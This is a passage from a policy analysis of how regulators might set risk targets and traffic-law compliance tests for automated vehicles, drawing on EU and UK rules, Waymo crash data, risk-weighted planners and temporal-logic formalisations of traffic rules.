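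Cautious driving can also encourage other people to drive more boldly. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the gaps ahead of Waymo's cars are smaller because some drivers may exploit a car that never contests a gap, while others may trust it to brake reliably. These gaps are less dangerous than they sound, since in 91% of cases the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap was not closing. They recommend that automated cars add a buffer of at least 2 metres. That might protect a car during one cut-in, but, like the long RSS distances, it makes room for the next driver to move in.

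## Setting how much risk a vehicle may take or impose

A regulator can directly limit the expected harm from a car's driving, which limits on gaps and driving style do not do. Expected harm is the probability of each injury multiplied by its severity, added up over everyone exposed. Suppose a manoeuvre gives a cyclist a one-in-a-million chance of an injury rated 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a passenger the same chance of an injury rated 0.1. Its expected harm is 0.6 in a million.

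A regulator can cap the rate of harm, for example in deaths per hour of driving, or require that automated vehicles cause less harm than human drivers, a condition known as a positive risk balance. Both rules concern total harm, which a car could reduce while shifting risk from its passengers to people outside. A regulator may therefore also want rules on how the car distributes risk between the two groups.

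### The EU's fatality figure

The European Commission's 2022 regulation lets the maker define its own acceptance criteria, but the maker must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the art. In a footnote, the Commission writes that one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) "could be considered" for bringing an ADS to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A maker may use a different measure if it can show that the result leaves no unreasonable risk, so an authority would struggle to refuse approval just because a maker ignored the footnote. The Commission's 2026 amendment did not change the footnote.

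The definition of unreasonable risk has more legal force. Risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is a weak form of positive risk balance, because the automated vehicle only has to match human drivers, and the definition does not exclude drunk or distracted drivers from the comparison. The British Act's aim of safer roads overall is also a positive risk balance.

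Counting deaths per hour favours slow vehicles. At 50 km/h, the EU figure equals 2 deaths per billion kilometres, but a shuttle averaging 25 km/h would be allowed 4 over the same distance and a coach averaging 100 km/h only 1. The US rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles is about 6.8 per billion kilometres. The EU figure is therefore fairly demanding for a car in town, although this compares a European limit with deaths on American roads.

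### Thirty million hours without a death

No maker can prove such a rate by test driving before launch. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, a maker has to drive without a death until this chance falls to 5% for *r* = 10⁻⁷. That takes 3.0 / 10⁻⁷, or about 30 million hours, which is 1.5 billion km at 50 km/h.

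The EU's small-series scheme allows 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. A maker that registered all 1,500 every January and ran each vehicle ten hours a day would need almost three years to reach the required 30 million hours. One death would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, and two deaths to about 63 million.

Such a test would also reject many good vehicles. A vehicle twice as safe as the limit would cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 30 million hours and have only a 22% chance of causing none. Even a vehicle ten times as safe as the limit would fail about a quarter of the time. Simulation that concentrates on dangerous situations can reduce the driving required, as the section on evidence for learned policies explains, but its results depend on how well the simulation matches real traffic.

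### Britain's reasons against a numerical target

One respondent to Britain's 2025 call for evidence and one participant in the public workshops wanted a number. It could require automated vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest few per cent of them. The UK government declined, for three main reasons:

- Showing that a vehicle meets a number takes a great deal of data. Britain has no self-driving vehicles in service at scale, and its trials are too small and too local to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
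- A fair benchmark is hard to set. Safety varies by type of road, local data are thin, official statistics miss some collisions, and some police forces have had problems recording them. A bar that is too high would also delay the benefits.
- Collisions come to light only after the event, so the minister would not know whether a vehicle met the target when deciding whether to authorise it.

These are good reasons not to make a number a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons not to set a target for vehicles already in service. The government must monitor the fleet every year anyway, and problems with local police data should not much affect national trends. The government has also set a target for all British roads, to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. A similar target for automated vehicles, which the minister could review as mileage builds up, would avoid most of the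 difficulties on the list.

### Waymo's crash record

The United States already has a fleet large enough for such monitoring. Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
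| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, those that injured cyclists 86%, and those that injured motorcyclists 82%.

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that the British government cites. Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with the federal regulator. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes on non-freeway roads in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It doesn't adjust the human rates in the other two rows, which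 probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion from an earlier, smaller data set. They used companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

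These results do not show whether Waymo's fleet meets the EU's figure. The total distance is about 437 million km, less than a third of 1.5 billion km, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths. The benchmark also still covers all drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

A regulator also cannot apply these results to other companies. IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and does so voluntarily, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. An authority that wants to enforce a risk target therefore has to require every operator to report its mileage as well as its crashes. Sorting crash reports by hand will also become unworkable as fleets grow, according to *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS results.

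### Single manoeuvres and new software

A fleet average is a poor measure of the risk in any one manoeuvre. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark. If an update had made its cars take much greater risks at junctions and doubled that number to 30, its total would have risen from about 182 injury crashes to 197, and its overall reduction relative to the benchmark would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

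Waymo's injury crashes were 96% below the benchmark at junctions, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. *Rise of the machines* separates rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other, which Jang's ratio in the previous section could not do. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. This is good evidence against the claim that Waymo's braking makes its cars more likely than human-driven ones to be hit from behind, although it can't show whether gentler braking would have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

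The comparison leaves out some effects of aggressive driving. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle. If one of its cars cut in and the driver behind swerved into a third vehicle, that crash would not count. The human benchmark omits such crashes too, so the comparison is fair, but it can't show whether an automated fleet causes more of them.

New software poses a similar problem. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because dividing them would weaken the statistics. Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles. At the old rate, it would have 6.7 injury crashes on average. If it has 10, its true rate may have risen by half, but even at the old rate, it would have 10 or more about one time in seven. The expected number of serious injuries over that distance is about 0.1, so even a tenfold increase could easily go unnoticed. Waymo says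 that its crash record doesn't establish whether a release is safe enough, and it evaluates each release separately before launch.

### Rules on who bears the risk

A vehicle can satisfy a limit on total harm and still put some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 10 people in cars and 4 cyclists over some distance, while an automated fleet seriously injures 3 people in cars and 5 cyclists over the same distance. Total serious injuries fall from 14 to 8, but cyclists are worse off.

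The sixth British principle, which opposes a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, is meant for such cases. The draft does not define "disproportionate", and an increase of one injury could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether a group could complain if its risk fell much less than everyone else's. Publishing injury rates by group, as Waymo does, would at least let the public compare them.

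The EU's rules concern emergencies. If the ADS cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. It must not prioritise protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside, and its strategy for avoiding a crash or reducing its severity should consider each road user's vulnerability. The rules on personal characteristics and vulnerability are compatible if vulnerability refers to a person's situation, such as riding a bicycle, as is presumably intended.

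A learned policy receives camera images of children, adults and wheelchair users, and training may have taught it to respond to them differently without anyone intending this. An inspector can't look up how the policy treats age, because it has no variable for it, but an authority can repeat the same scene with different dummies and compare how the car brakes and steers. Not every difference is a fault. A careful driver slows down more for a child, who may run out, and the EU regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks. The ban on weighting people applies only when the car has to put one life or another at risk.

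### Planners that calculate risk

Some experimental planners choose a path by calculating the risk to each person. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) describes one that picks the path with the lowest total risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, add fairness to the calculation.

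Their planner repeatedly generates many possible paths. A neural network predicts where other road users may go, which gives the probability *p* of hitting each of them at every moment along each path. A second model, fitted to US crash data, estimates the harm *H* of each collision on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the chance of a serious injury. This model uses speeds, masses, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit, but no personal characteristics. A person's risk *R* on a path is the highest value of *p* × *H* along it.

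In the formula for the change of speed in a crash, each party's share is the other's mass divided by their combined mass. If an 1,800 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 95% of the change in speed and the car 5%. A planner that counted only its passengers' risk would therefore give little weight to avoiding cyclists.

For *n* people, the planner adds three costs, each with its own weight:

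- average risk, (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*
- inequality, the average difference in risk over all pairs of people
- worst case, the greatest harm *H* that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.

It then subtracts a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small discount because their vehicles bring more risk into traffic. As printed, the discount is not divided by *n*, although the average is. With three people and a 50% discount, the formula would then reward the planner for increasing the responsible person's risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues expressly want to prevent. This is probably a notation error, but an inspector should check for it in the code.

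The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above that limit only if no better kind of path exists, and it then chooses by risk alone. Below the limit, it weighs risk against comfort and travel time.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, along with a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group. The equal-weight planner posed substantially less risk to others than the selfish planner did, especially to pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk was similar. But in the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same harm under both planners. There were few crashes, and the simulated road users did not react to the car. The experiment therefore shows that the formulas change the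 risks a planner calculates, but offers little evidence that they prevent injuries.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, apply the same three costs to a learned policy. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward for driving well, on condition that the accumulated ethical cost stays below a limit η. During training, the algorithm maximises

reward − λ × (cost − η)

and increases the penalty λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. Dangerous moments are rare in the recorded traffic on which the policy trains, so the algorithm replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report that the policy reduced ethical risk compared with baseline methods while still driving well.

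This design has to rely heavily on the constraint to protect pedestrians, because the reward penalises hitting a pedestrian only slightly more than hitting a vehicle. The reward gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A collision also ends the run, so a car that would otherwise have arrived loses 35 points for hitting a vehicle and 40 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

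Geisslinger and colleagues' planner calculates a risk for every path while driving, so the vehicle can log the figure for an inspector. Li and Okhrin's algorithm uses the risk formula only in training, and the finished policy outputs a speed and a position in the lane but no risk figure. A regulator could require a particular η, but the limit applies to an average over the training situations, and the policy may exceed it in any single one.

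### Two ways to pass a cyclist

An example shows how much the choice of principle matters. An automated car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The automated car can pass the cyclist with 1.5 metres of clearance, or with 2.5 metres by moving further into the oncoming lane. The figures below are invented and show risks per 100 million passes.

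| | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2.5 m |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 1.5 m |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 1.5 m |
| Total risk | 10 | 10.6 | 1.5 m |
| Average difference between people | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 m |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 m |

A planner that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist. So does one that minimises only its own occupants' risk, because the cyclist bears all the danger of a close pass. A planner that aims to spread risk equally gives the cyclist more room. The worst-case principle also favours the close pass, because a head-on crash would do more harm than hitting the cyclist, and the principle ignores how unlikely the head-on crash is.

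Small changes in the inputs can reverse the ranking by total risk. If the chance of a head-on crash is 5 in 100 million instead of 6, the total for the wide pass falls to 9, making it the lower-risk option. No practical test could distinguish those two probabilities. Applying a 10% responsibility discount to the risk borne by both car drivers and the passenger also reverses the ranking, because it reduces the wide pass's total to about 9.6.

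Even when the principles are combined with equal weights, one of them can decide the outcome alone. With γ = 1, the worst-case cost is 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the pass, while the other two costs are less than one in ten million, so the worst case determines the choice and the car passes close. It passes wide only if γ is at least 77. An authority should therefore ask to see the decisions the weights produce as well as the weights.

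A cap on the risk to any one person gives a clearer result. A limit of 5 per 100 million rules out the close pass but allows the wide one, while a limit of 4 rules out both, so the car stays behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has gone. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their own cap with a car that stays behind cyclists because overtaking is too risky.

The cap still needs a number. Suppose a car passes one cyclist an hour, and the maker allots a tenth of the EU's fatality figure to this manoeuvre. That allows one death per 100 million passes, and confirming it would take about 300 million passes without a death. An authority can't check that rate directly, but it can use its own risk model to turn the cap into a minimum clearance at each speed, then measure the clearance on a track. This also works for a learned policy that never calculates a risk.

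### Objections to pricing harm

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that society already trades safety for faster journeys through speed limits and rules on safe distances, and that a car that accepted no risk would never move. Many people still object to putting injuries on a numerical scale at all, because it seems to make a person's safety something to trade. A learned policy makes the same trade implicitly. Public authorities set speed limits openly and for everyone, but a company sets the weights in its planner, so the comparison with speed limits supports publishing the numbers and having a public body approve them.

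Adding up harm can also let small gains for many people outweigh a grave danger to one. By this calculation, saving a million passengers a few seconds each might justify a serious injury. A cap on individual risk prevents the most extreme trade-offs, but below the cap Geisslinger and colleagues' planner still trades risk against time and comfort. A stricter rule would let the planner consider time only when choosing between paths of nearly equal risk. The car would then drive more slowly and wait more often, which has its own drawbacks in traffic.

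Another objection is that the risk estimates may be inaccurate. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner accounts only for uncertainty about where others will go, leaving out, for example, the chance that its sensors miss someone. They acknowledge that any bias in the risk model carries over into the planner's decisions. If the model underestimates how often cyclists swerve, the planner will pass them too closely even though its calculated distribution of risk appears fair. Comparing predicted risks with the crashes and near misses of vehicles in service can correct such errors over time, but not before the first approval.

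The discount for responsibility is the hardest part to defend. It is meant to stop people from exploiting cautious cars, for instance by stepping out in front of them knowing they will stop. But a car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running from an attacker, and a small child may break a traffic rule without understanding it. Geisslinger and colleagues raise the attacker case themselves and accept that a planner has to work with limited information. A regulator could reasonably allow the discount for motor vehicles and forbid it for people on foot.

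Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open, call for a social consensus on them, and suggest that countries or even individual users might want different values. Letting individuals choose would be a mistake because, as they note, passengers have an incentive to prefer a car that protects them whatever the harm to others. The EU's rule would forbid any setting that let passengers rank their own lives above those of people outside the car.

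## Turning traffic law into rules a computer can check

Traffic law already contains many limits that legislatures have approved, whereas someone has to choose the number in a risk target. The UN regulation and Britain's draft principles both call for an ADS to obey traffic law. To check whether a learned policy does so, an authority needs a version of the law that a computer can compare with a recorded drive. Speed limits are easy to convert, but most other rules are not.

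### Why compliance is hard to test

Many traffic rules depend on vague terms. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for US state traffic laws, forbids following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent". A plan written for the US Federal Highway Administration, *Automated Driving Systems Operational Behavior and Traffic Regulations Information* (Garrett, Ma and colleagues, 2024), concludes that nobody can turn such codes into algorithms without adding measurable values. Courts clarify some of these terms, but their rulings don't always lead to a change in the statute, so a computer that has only the statute will miss some of them.

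Exceptions are another difficulty. Officials told Garrett and colleagues that it is sometimes acceptable in practice to disobey the law, for instance to get past an incident. People do this when everyone else does or when the police direct them, and it is unclear how an ADS would recognise these situations. A British proposal for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, partly addresses this. It calls for the ADS to have a strategy for instructions such as "pull over" or "avoid this road", whether given by siren, light bar, written sign or loudspeaker. The maker may rely on remote staff or let an officer drive the car. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a 2025 survey, lists research on formalising exceptions to traffic rules.

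Traffic rules also vary between US jurisdictions, including those on turning right at a red light, entering a junction on yellow and staying in the left lane of a motorway. Some rules have no sign, such as default speed limits and the duty to move over for emergency workers. Others apply only at certain times, such as a school-zone limit in force from 2 to 4 p.m. on school days. Road agencies told Garrett and colleagues that their records of signs are not always well kept, and that a digital copy of every sign would quickly become unmanageable.

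### One rule, from legal text to score

To turn the American rule against following too closely into one a computer can check, for example, someone has to define "following" and "too closely". Suppose that a car is following when another vehicle is ahead of it in the same lane, that a headway below 1.5 seconds is too close, and that the car has four seconds to drop back after another vehicle cuts in. The statute contains none of these numbers. The EU has filled a similar gap with its braking and reaction values for turns and crossings, which apply only "in the absence of more specific traffic rules", according to the text on EUR-Lex.

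Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, can then express the rule:

always ( following and no cut-in in the last 4 s → headway ≥ 1.5 s )

The arrow means "if … then". Other operators include "eventually", which means that something must happen at some point, and "until", which can express the rule that a car at a stop sign must stay out of the junction until it has stood still. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. Linear temporal logic can express order but not duration, so it cannot state the four seconds. *TR2MTL* (2024) recommends metric or signal temporal logic for rules with time limits. It also lists the rules that researchers had formalised by hand from German law and the Vienna Convention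 on Road Traffic, including those for junctions, motorways and overtaking.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, explain how signal temporal logic gives a drive a score as well as a pass or fail. The statement "headway ≥ 1.5 s" scores the headway minus 1.5, so a positive number is a margin and a negative one a shortfall. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the higher of two scores, and "always" takes the lowest score over the whole drive. A moment when the "if" part is false can't lower the result. In this invented drive, another car cuts in at 3 seconds:

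| Time (s) | Headway (s) | Headway minus 1.5 | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | +0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 1.8 | +0.3 | yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.7 | no, recent cut-in |
| 6 | 1.2 | −0.3 | no, recent cut-in |
| 8 | 1.6 | +0.1 | yes |
| 10 | 1.4 | −0.1 | yes |

The drive scores −0.1, so the car broke the rule by a tenth of a second. If the required headway were 1.3 seconds, the drive would pass with +0.1. If the grace period were two seconds instead of four, it would score −0.3. Although the formula is exact, the result depends on the required headway and the grace period, neither of which the legislature chose.

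The score reflects only the worst moment, so a car that is 0.1 seconds too close for a moment scores the same as one that is 0.1 seconds too close for an hour. A car that never meets another vehicle gets the highest possible score, so the authority has to confirm that the situation the rule covers arose during the test. A formula that combines several rules compares seconds with metres or km/h unless someone puts them on a common scale.

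A numerical score also helps find failures. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules as formulas, then used a search algorithm to vary simulated motorway traffic and push the score as low as possible. A negative score proves a violation. A search that finds none doesn't prove compliance, because it may have missed a violation, and no general method can decide whether such a system always satisfies a formula.

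### Which rule gives way

Traffic rules that are clear individually can still conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and clocks that software can analyse, and running several together to identify conflicts. Someone still has to decide which rule takes priority in each conflict.

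Engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed one method in 2019, called "rulebooks". A rulebook gives every possible drive a violation score for each rule, with zero for full compliance, and ranks the rules by priority. Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule on which A does worse, A does better on some rule of higher priority. If the ranking is complete, the better drive is the one with the lower score on the highest-priority rule where their scores differ. The ranking may also leave some rules with no set order between them, and the manufacturer is then free to choose.

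In a rulebook that ranks safety above travel time, no amount of saved time can make up for lost safety. Many planners instead use weighted sums, in which enough saved time can make up for some lost safety. The strict ranking is rigid, however, since an extra centimetre of clearance would outweigh an hour's delay. A usable rulebook therefore needs thresholds above which more clearance no longer counts.

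### A van beside a solid line

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane, and a solid line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. The automated car behind it can wait until the van leaves or cross the line when the road is clear.

To pass the van safely, the car must be able to see far ahead. If it starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and travels 25 metres on the wrong side of the road, it is there for five seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time. To be back in its lane two seconds before the oncoming car arrives, the passing car must start with about 122 metres of clear road, but the van may block its view of that distance.

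Say the van's driver needs ten minutes, an oncoming car is 110 metres away, and the road will be clear in 20 seconds. The table gives the violation scores for each choice:

| Rule | Wait for the van | Cross now | Cross in 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a 2 s margin to oncoming traffic | 0 | 0.9 s short | 0 |
| Do not cross the solid line | 0 | 5 s across | 5 s across |
| Do not hold up traffic | 600 s | 0 | 20 s |

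If the rules are ranked in the table's order, the car waits ten minutes. If delay ranks above the line rule, it crosses after 20 seconds. It does not cross now under either ranking, but it might under a weighted sum. If one second of lost margin counted as much as 20 seconds of delay, the penalty would be 18 points for crossing now and 20 for crossing after 20 seconds, plus the same penalty in both cases for breaking the line rule.

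If avoiding delay ranks above staying on the correct side of a solid line, the car will cross the line to save one second. Counting only delay beyond, say, 30 seconds would fix that. But the car would still pull out past a queue at a slow traffic light, so the rule also has to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in traffic. People tell them apart by small clues such as hazard lights, an open rear door or an empty driver's seat. A formula can use this distinction, but a learned perception system has to make it, and the rule will be no more reliable than that system.

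An exception in the law may remove the conflict between the rules. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. A British authority would mainly have to define "necessary" and "clear", and could use a figure such as 122 metres to define "clear". Without an exception, the car could fail one UN duty or the other whatever it does, because waiting may disrupt traffic unreasonably and crossing the line breaks a traffic rule.

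### Deriving requirements with language models

Writing rules by hand is slow. China's road safety research institute has written 398 criteria across 12 core driving tasks for judging whether an ADS obeys traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025). Inspectors are applying this testing method in China's pilot project for Level 3 cars. The criteria cover only China, and each change in the law may require more work.

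Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a language model for much of the conversion from law to rules. They split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and built a catalogue of 227 tags for traffic situations, such as "T-intersection". The model identifies which tags each provision mentions. In a given situation, the software retrieves every provision whose tags are all present, and the model sorts their contents into things the car must do and things it must not do.

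The method found about 95% of the correct tags for the provisions, and about 76% of the tags it assigned were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative. A surplus tag can stop a provision from being applied where it should be, because a provision applies only when all of its tags are present. If the model wrongly adds "intersection" to a rule about traffic lights, the software won't apply that rule at a light between junctions.

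Jian and colleagues then tested the derived requirements on 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios, which they reduced to 896 distinct combinations of tags. They wrote the correct requirements for each combination by hand.

| Word overlap with the correct requirements (F1) | Model alone | Best alternative | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car must do | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| What the car must not do | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

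The new method roughly doubled the best alternative's scores, but a regulator would still need to check its output. The test measures shared words, so a requirement with the wrong distance loses credit for only one word. The model on its own did well on questions from the driving-licence exam but badly when it had to work out the duties in a particular situation, so good exam-style answers do not show that a system can apply the law. All the methods used the same fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes.

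The team also built an onboard monitor that detects and records violations as they happen but does not intervene. (The section on evidence for learned policies covers monitors that can override the car.) At a national competition, it checked 20 automated vehicles from research institutions as they drove on real roads among virtual traffic, in 15 situations the team had designed to provoke violations. More than half of the vehicles failed to give way properly, for example to emergency vehicles or to pedestrians on a crossing. Seventeen of the 20 crossed or straddled lane markings illegally.

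Experts confirmed the monitor's results, but Jian and colleagues give no figure for violations it missed. The simulation could also supply the positions of the virtual vehicles, whereas on an ordinary road a monitor would have to rely on sensors, which can make the same mistakes as the car's own. The violation rates are a poor guide to everyday driving, because the situations were designed to induce violations. But they do suggest, in line with Jian and colleagues' interpretation, that many research vehicles treat a pedestrian at a crossing as an obstacle to avoid and not as someone with priority.

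### A public database of traffic rules

If every manufacturer makes its own digital version of the law, an authority has to check each one. The US Federal Highway Administration has tried out a shared version. Its prototype database links each regulation to the area where it applies, the manoeuvres it allows or forbids, and the signs or signals that mark it, with their locations and hours. Garrett and colleagues expect that a qualified person would still have to interpret each regulation before it is added to the database.

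The Federal Highway Administration's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Operational Behavior and Traffic Regulations Information* (2021) describes a driving-simulator demonstration in which the car looks up the rules for its location and updates the list every few seconds. A program reduces each rule to four items: an action, a direction, a type of road and a signal. It describes the car's planned path in the same form and compares it with the rules. If the plan matches no permitted action, the car has to plan again.

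The agency tried two rules. Where the database listed a ban on turning right on red, the car ended its planned path at the stop line and waited for green. Where it listed the left lane as reserved for overtaking, the car moved back to the middle lane after passing a slower vehicle. Without that rule, the car stayed in the left lane. The same software therefore drove differently under different laws, with no retraining. The check needs only a planned path, so it could also work with an end-to-end model that outputs one.

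However, both rules can be checked with a yes or no, and neither contains a word like "prudent". The planner also gives illegal plans a heavy penalty, which it weighs against efficiency and safety. The Federal Highway Administration expects the penalty to keep the car from choosing illegal plans, but an inspector would have to confirm that saving time can never outweigh it.

Garrett, Ma and Monteiro (2024), in *ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook*, propose that agencies and companies agree on a voluntary data format for traffic rules and later hand it to a standards body. A common format would make the rules easier to share, but they would still differ from state to state.

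### Breaking rules as careful people do

Careful drivers sometimes break traffic rules. They swerve across a line to avoid a child, and many keep up with motorway traffic that is going faster than the limit. Should an automated car be allowed to do the same?

Swerving across a painted line to avoid a child is the easier case. It would be absurd for a car to hit the child in order to obey the lane marking, and a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above obeying lane markings prevents this. Jian and colleagues built their monitor to detect violations, but they also want future systems to be able to depart from rules when safety may justify it.

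People disagree more about speeding. Suppose the limit is 110 km/h and traffic flows at 125 km/h, with three seconds between vehicles. About every 25 seconds, a driver catches up with a car that keeps to the limit and has to brake or change lanes. This is a hazard, and the slower car partly causes it by obeying the law. But if two cars brake equally hard from the same point, one from 110 km/h and the other from 125, the faster car is still doing 59 km/h where the slower one stops.

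The UK government's draft strongly favours obeying traffic law. Its first principle mentions speed limits and states no exception, and its tenth compares automated vehicles with drivers who follow traffic rules. A maker therefore could not defend speeding by pointing to the cars around it, although the minister only has to take the principles into account. China's method likewise holds an ADS to the same rules as human drivers. The EU regulation is less clear. It requires a car joining a motorway to adapt its speed to the traffic flow without mentioning the speed limit, whereas its clause on toll stations mentions both.

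Learned policies make the question more urgent, because a policy trained on recordings of ordinary traffic can learn to speed as local drivers do without anyone having decided that it should. A manufacturer's choice about speeding also applies to a whole fleet, rather than to one car as an individual driver's does.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide when an automated car may depart from a traffic rule, since they can change the rule openly and for everyone. If 125 km/h is safe on a road, a legislature can raise the limit for human drivers too. But legislatures act slowly and can't foresee every case in which a lane is blocked. A regulator can publish conditions, such as how long a car must wait behind a van, and revise them as evidence comes in. However, approving a vehicle does not by itself change traffic law, and a court could still find that the car broke it. Manufacturers know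 their vehicles best, but they have an incentive to permit more departures because their customers want to arrive sooner. The US industry's proposal to judge compliance with traffic rules by the absence of unreasonable risk would in practice leave much of the decision to manufacturers.

In a workable system, the legislature would decide which traffic rules a vehicle may break and for what purpose, the regulator would set the numerical limits, and the manufacturer would log every deviation with its reason. On that basis, there is a good case for an exception for blocked lanes. The case for a speeding exception is weak, because the legislature has already set the speed limit and can change it.

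### Courtesy and negotiation

Even a complete set of formulas would leave out much of how people share a road. Garrett and colleagues note that drivers settle unclear situations by custom and negotiation, often with a hand gesture or a look. For example, when two cars meet on a street that parked vehicles have narrowed to one lane, the law may not settle who goes first, so one driver flashes the headlights and pulls in to let the other through. They also warn that an ADS may fall back on a cautious reading of the rules that goes against local custom, such as waiting for a gap that the other driver thinks they have already offered.

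A car can also drive inconsiderately without breaking the law. If it always takes priority when it legally can, it never lets anyone out of a side street, and no formula derived from the law will count that as a violation. An authority could measure how often the car gives way when it doesn't have to and compare that rate with the rate for careful local drivers. It would be hard to require a minimum rate, though, because a driver who stops to let one person out also holds up everyone behind.

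## Scenario tests and driving examinations

To check a requirement before approval, an authority has to put the vehicle in situations where it might violate that requirement. The authority can stage these situations in a simulator or on a test track, or it can send an examiner out in the car to judge how it drives on public roads. Staged tests suit numerical requirements, because the tester can repeat the situation and measure the result. Examiners can also judge behaviour that nobody has turned into a formula, such as how considerately the car drives when it meets another on a narrow street.

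### From a sentence to a test run

A scenario describes a traffic situation and its parameters. Engineers usually start with a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses the road in front of the car". They then give each parameter a range, for example 10 to 60 km/h for the car and 3 to 5 km/h for the pedestrian. Finally, they choose one value from each range to define a concrete run, which has a pass criterion.

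The European Commission's 2022 regulation supplies part of a test for how a car responds to people crossing the road. On urban and rural roads, an automated driving system travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. This applies whatever manoeuvre the car is making, so a tester can stage the crossing during a turn as well as on a straight road.

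The rule does not fix how far away the car is when the pedestrian steps out, which largely determines how hard the test is. Suppose the pedestrian stands in full view at the kerb while the car approaches at 60 km/h. With the short braking delay that the EU's cut-in rule assumes, the car needs this much braking to stop in time:

| Car's distance when the pedestrian steps out | Time away | Braking needed |
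|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 3.0 s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 33 m | 2.0 s | 4.8 m/s² |
| 27 m | 1.6 s | 6.1 m/s² |
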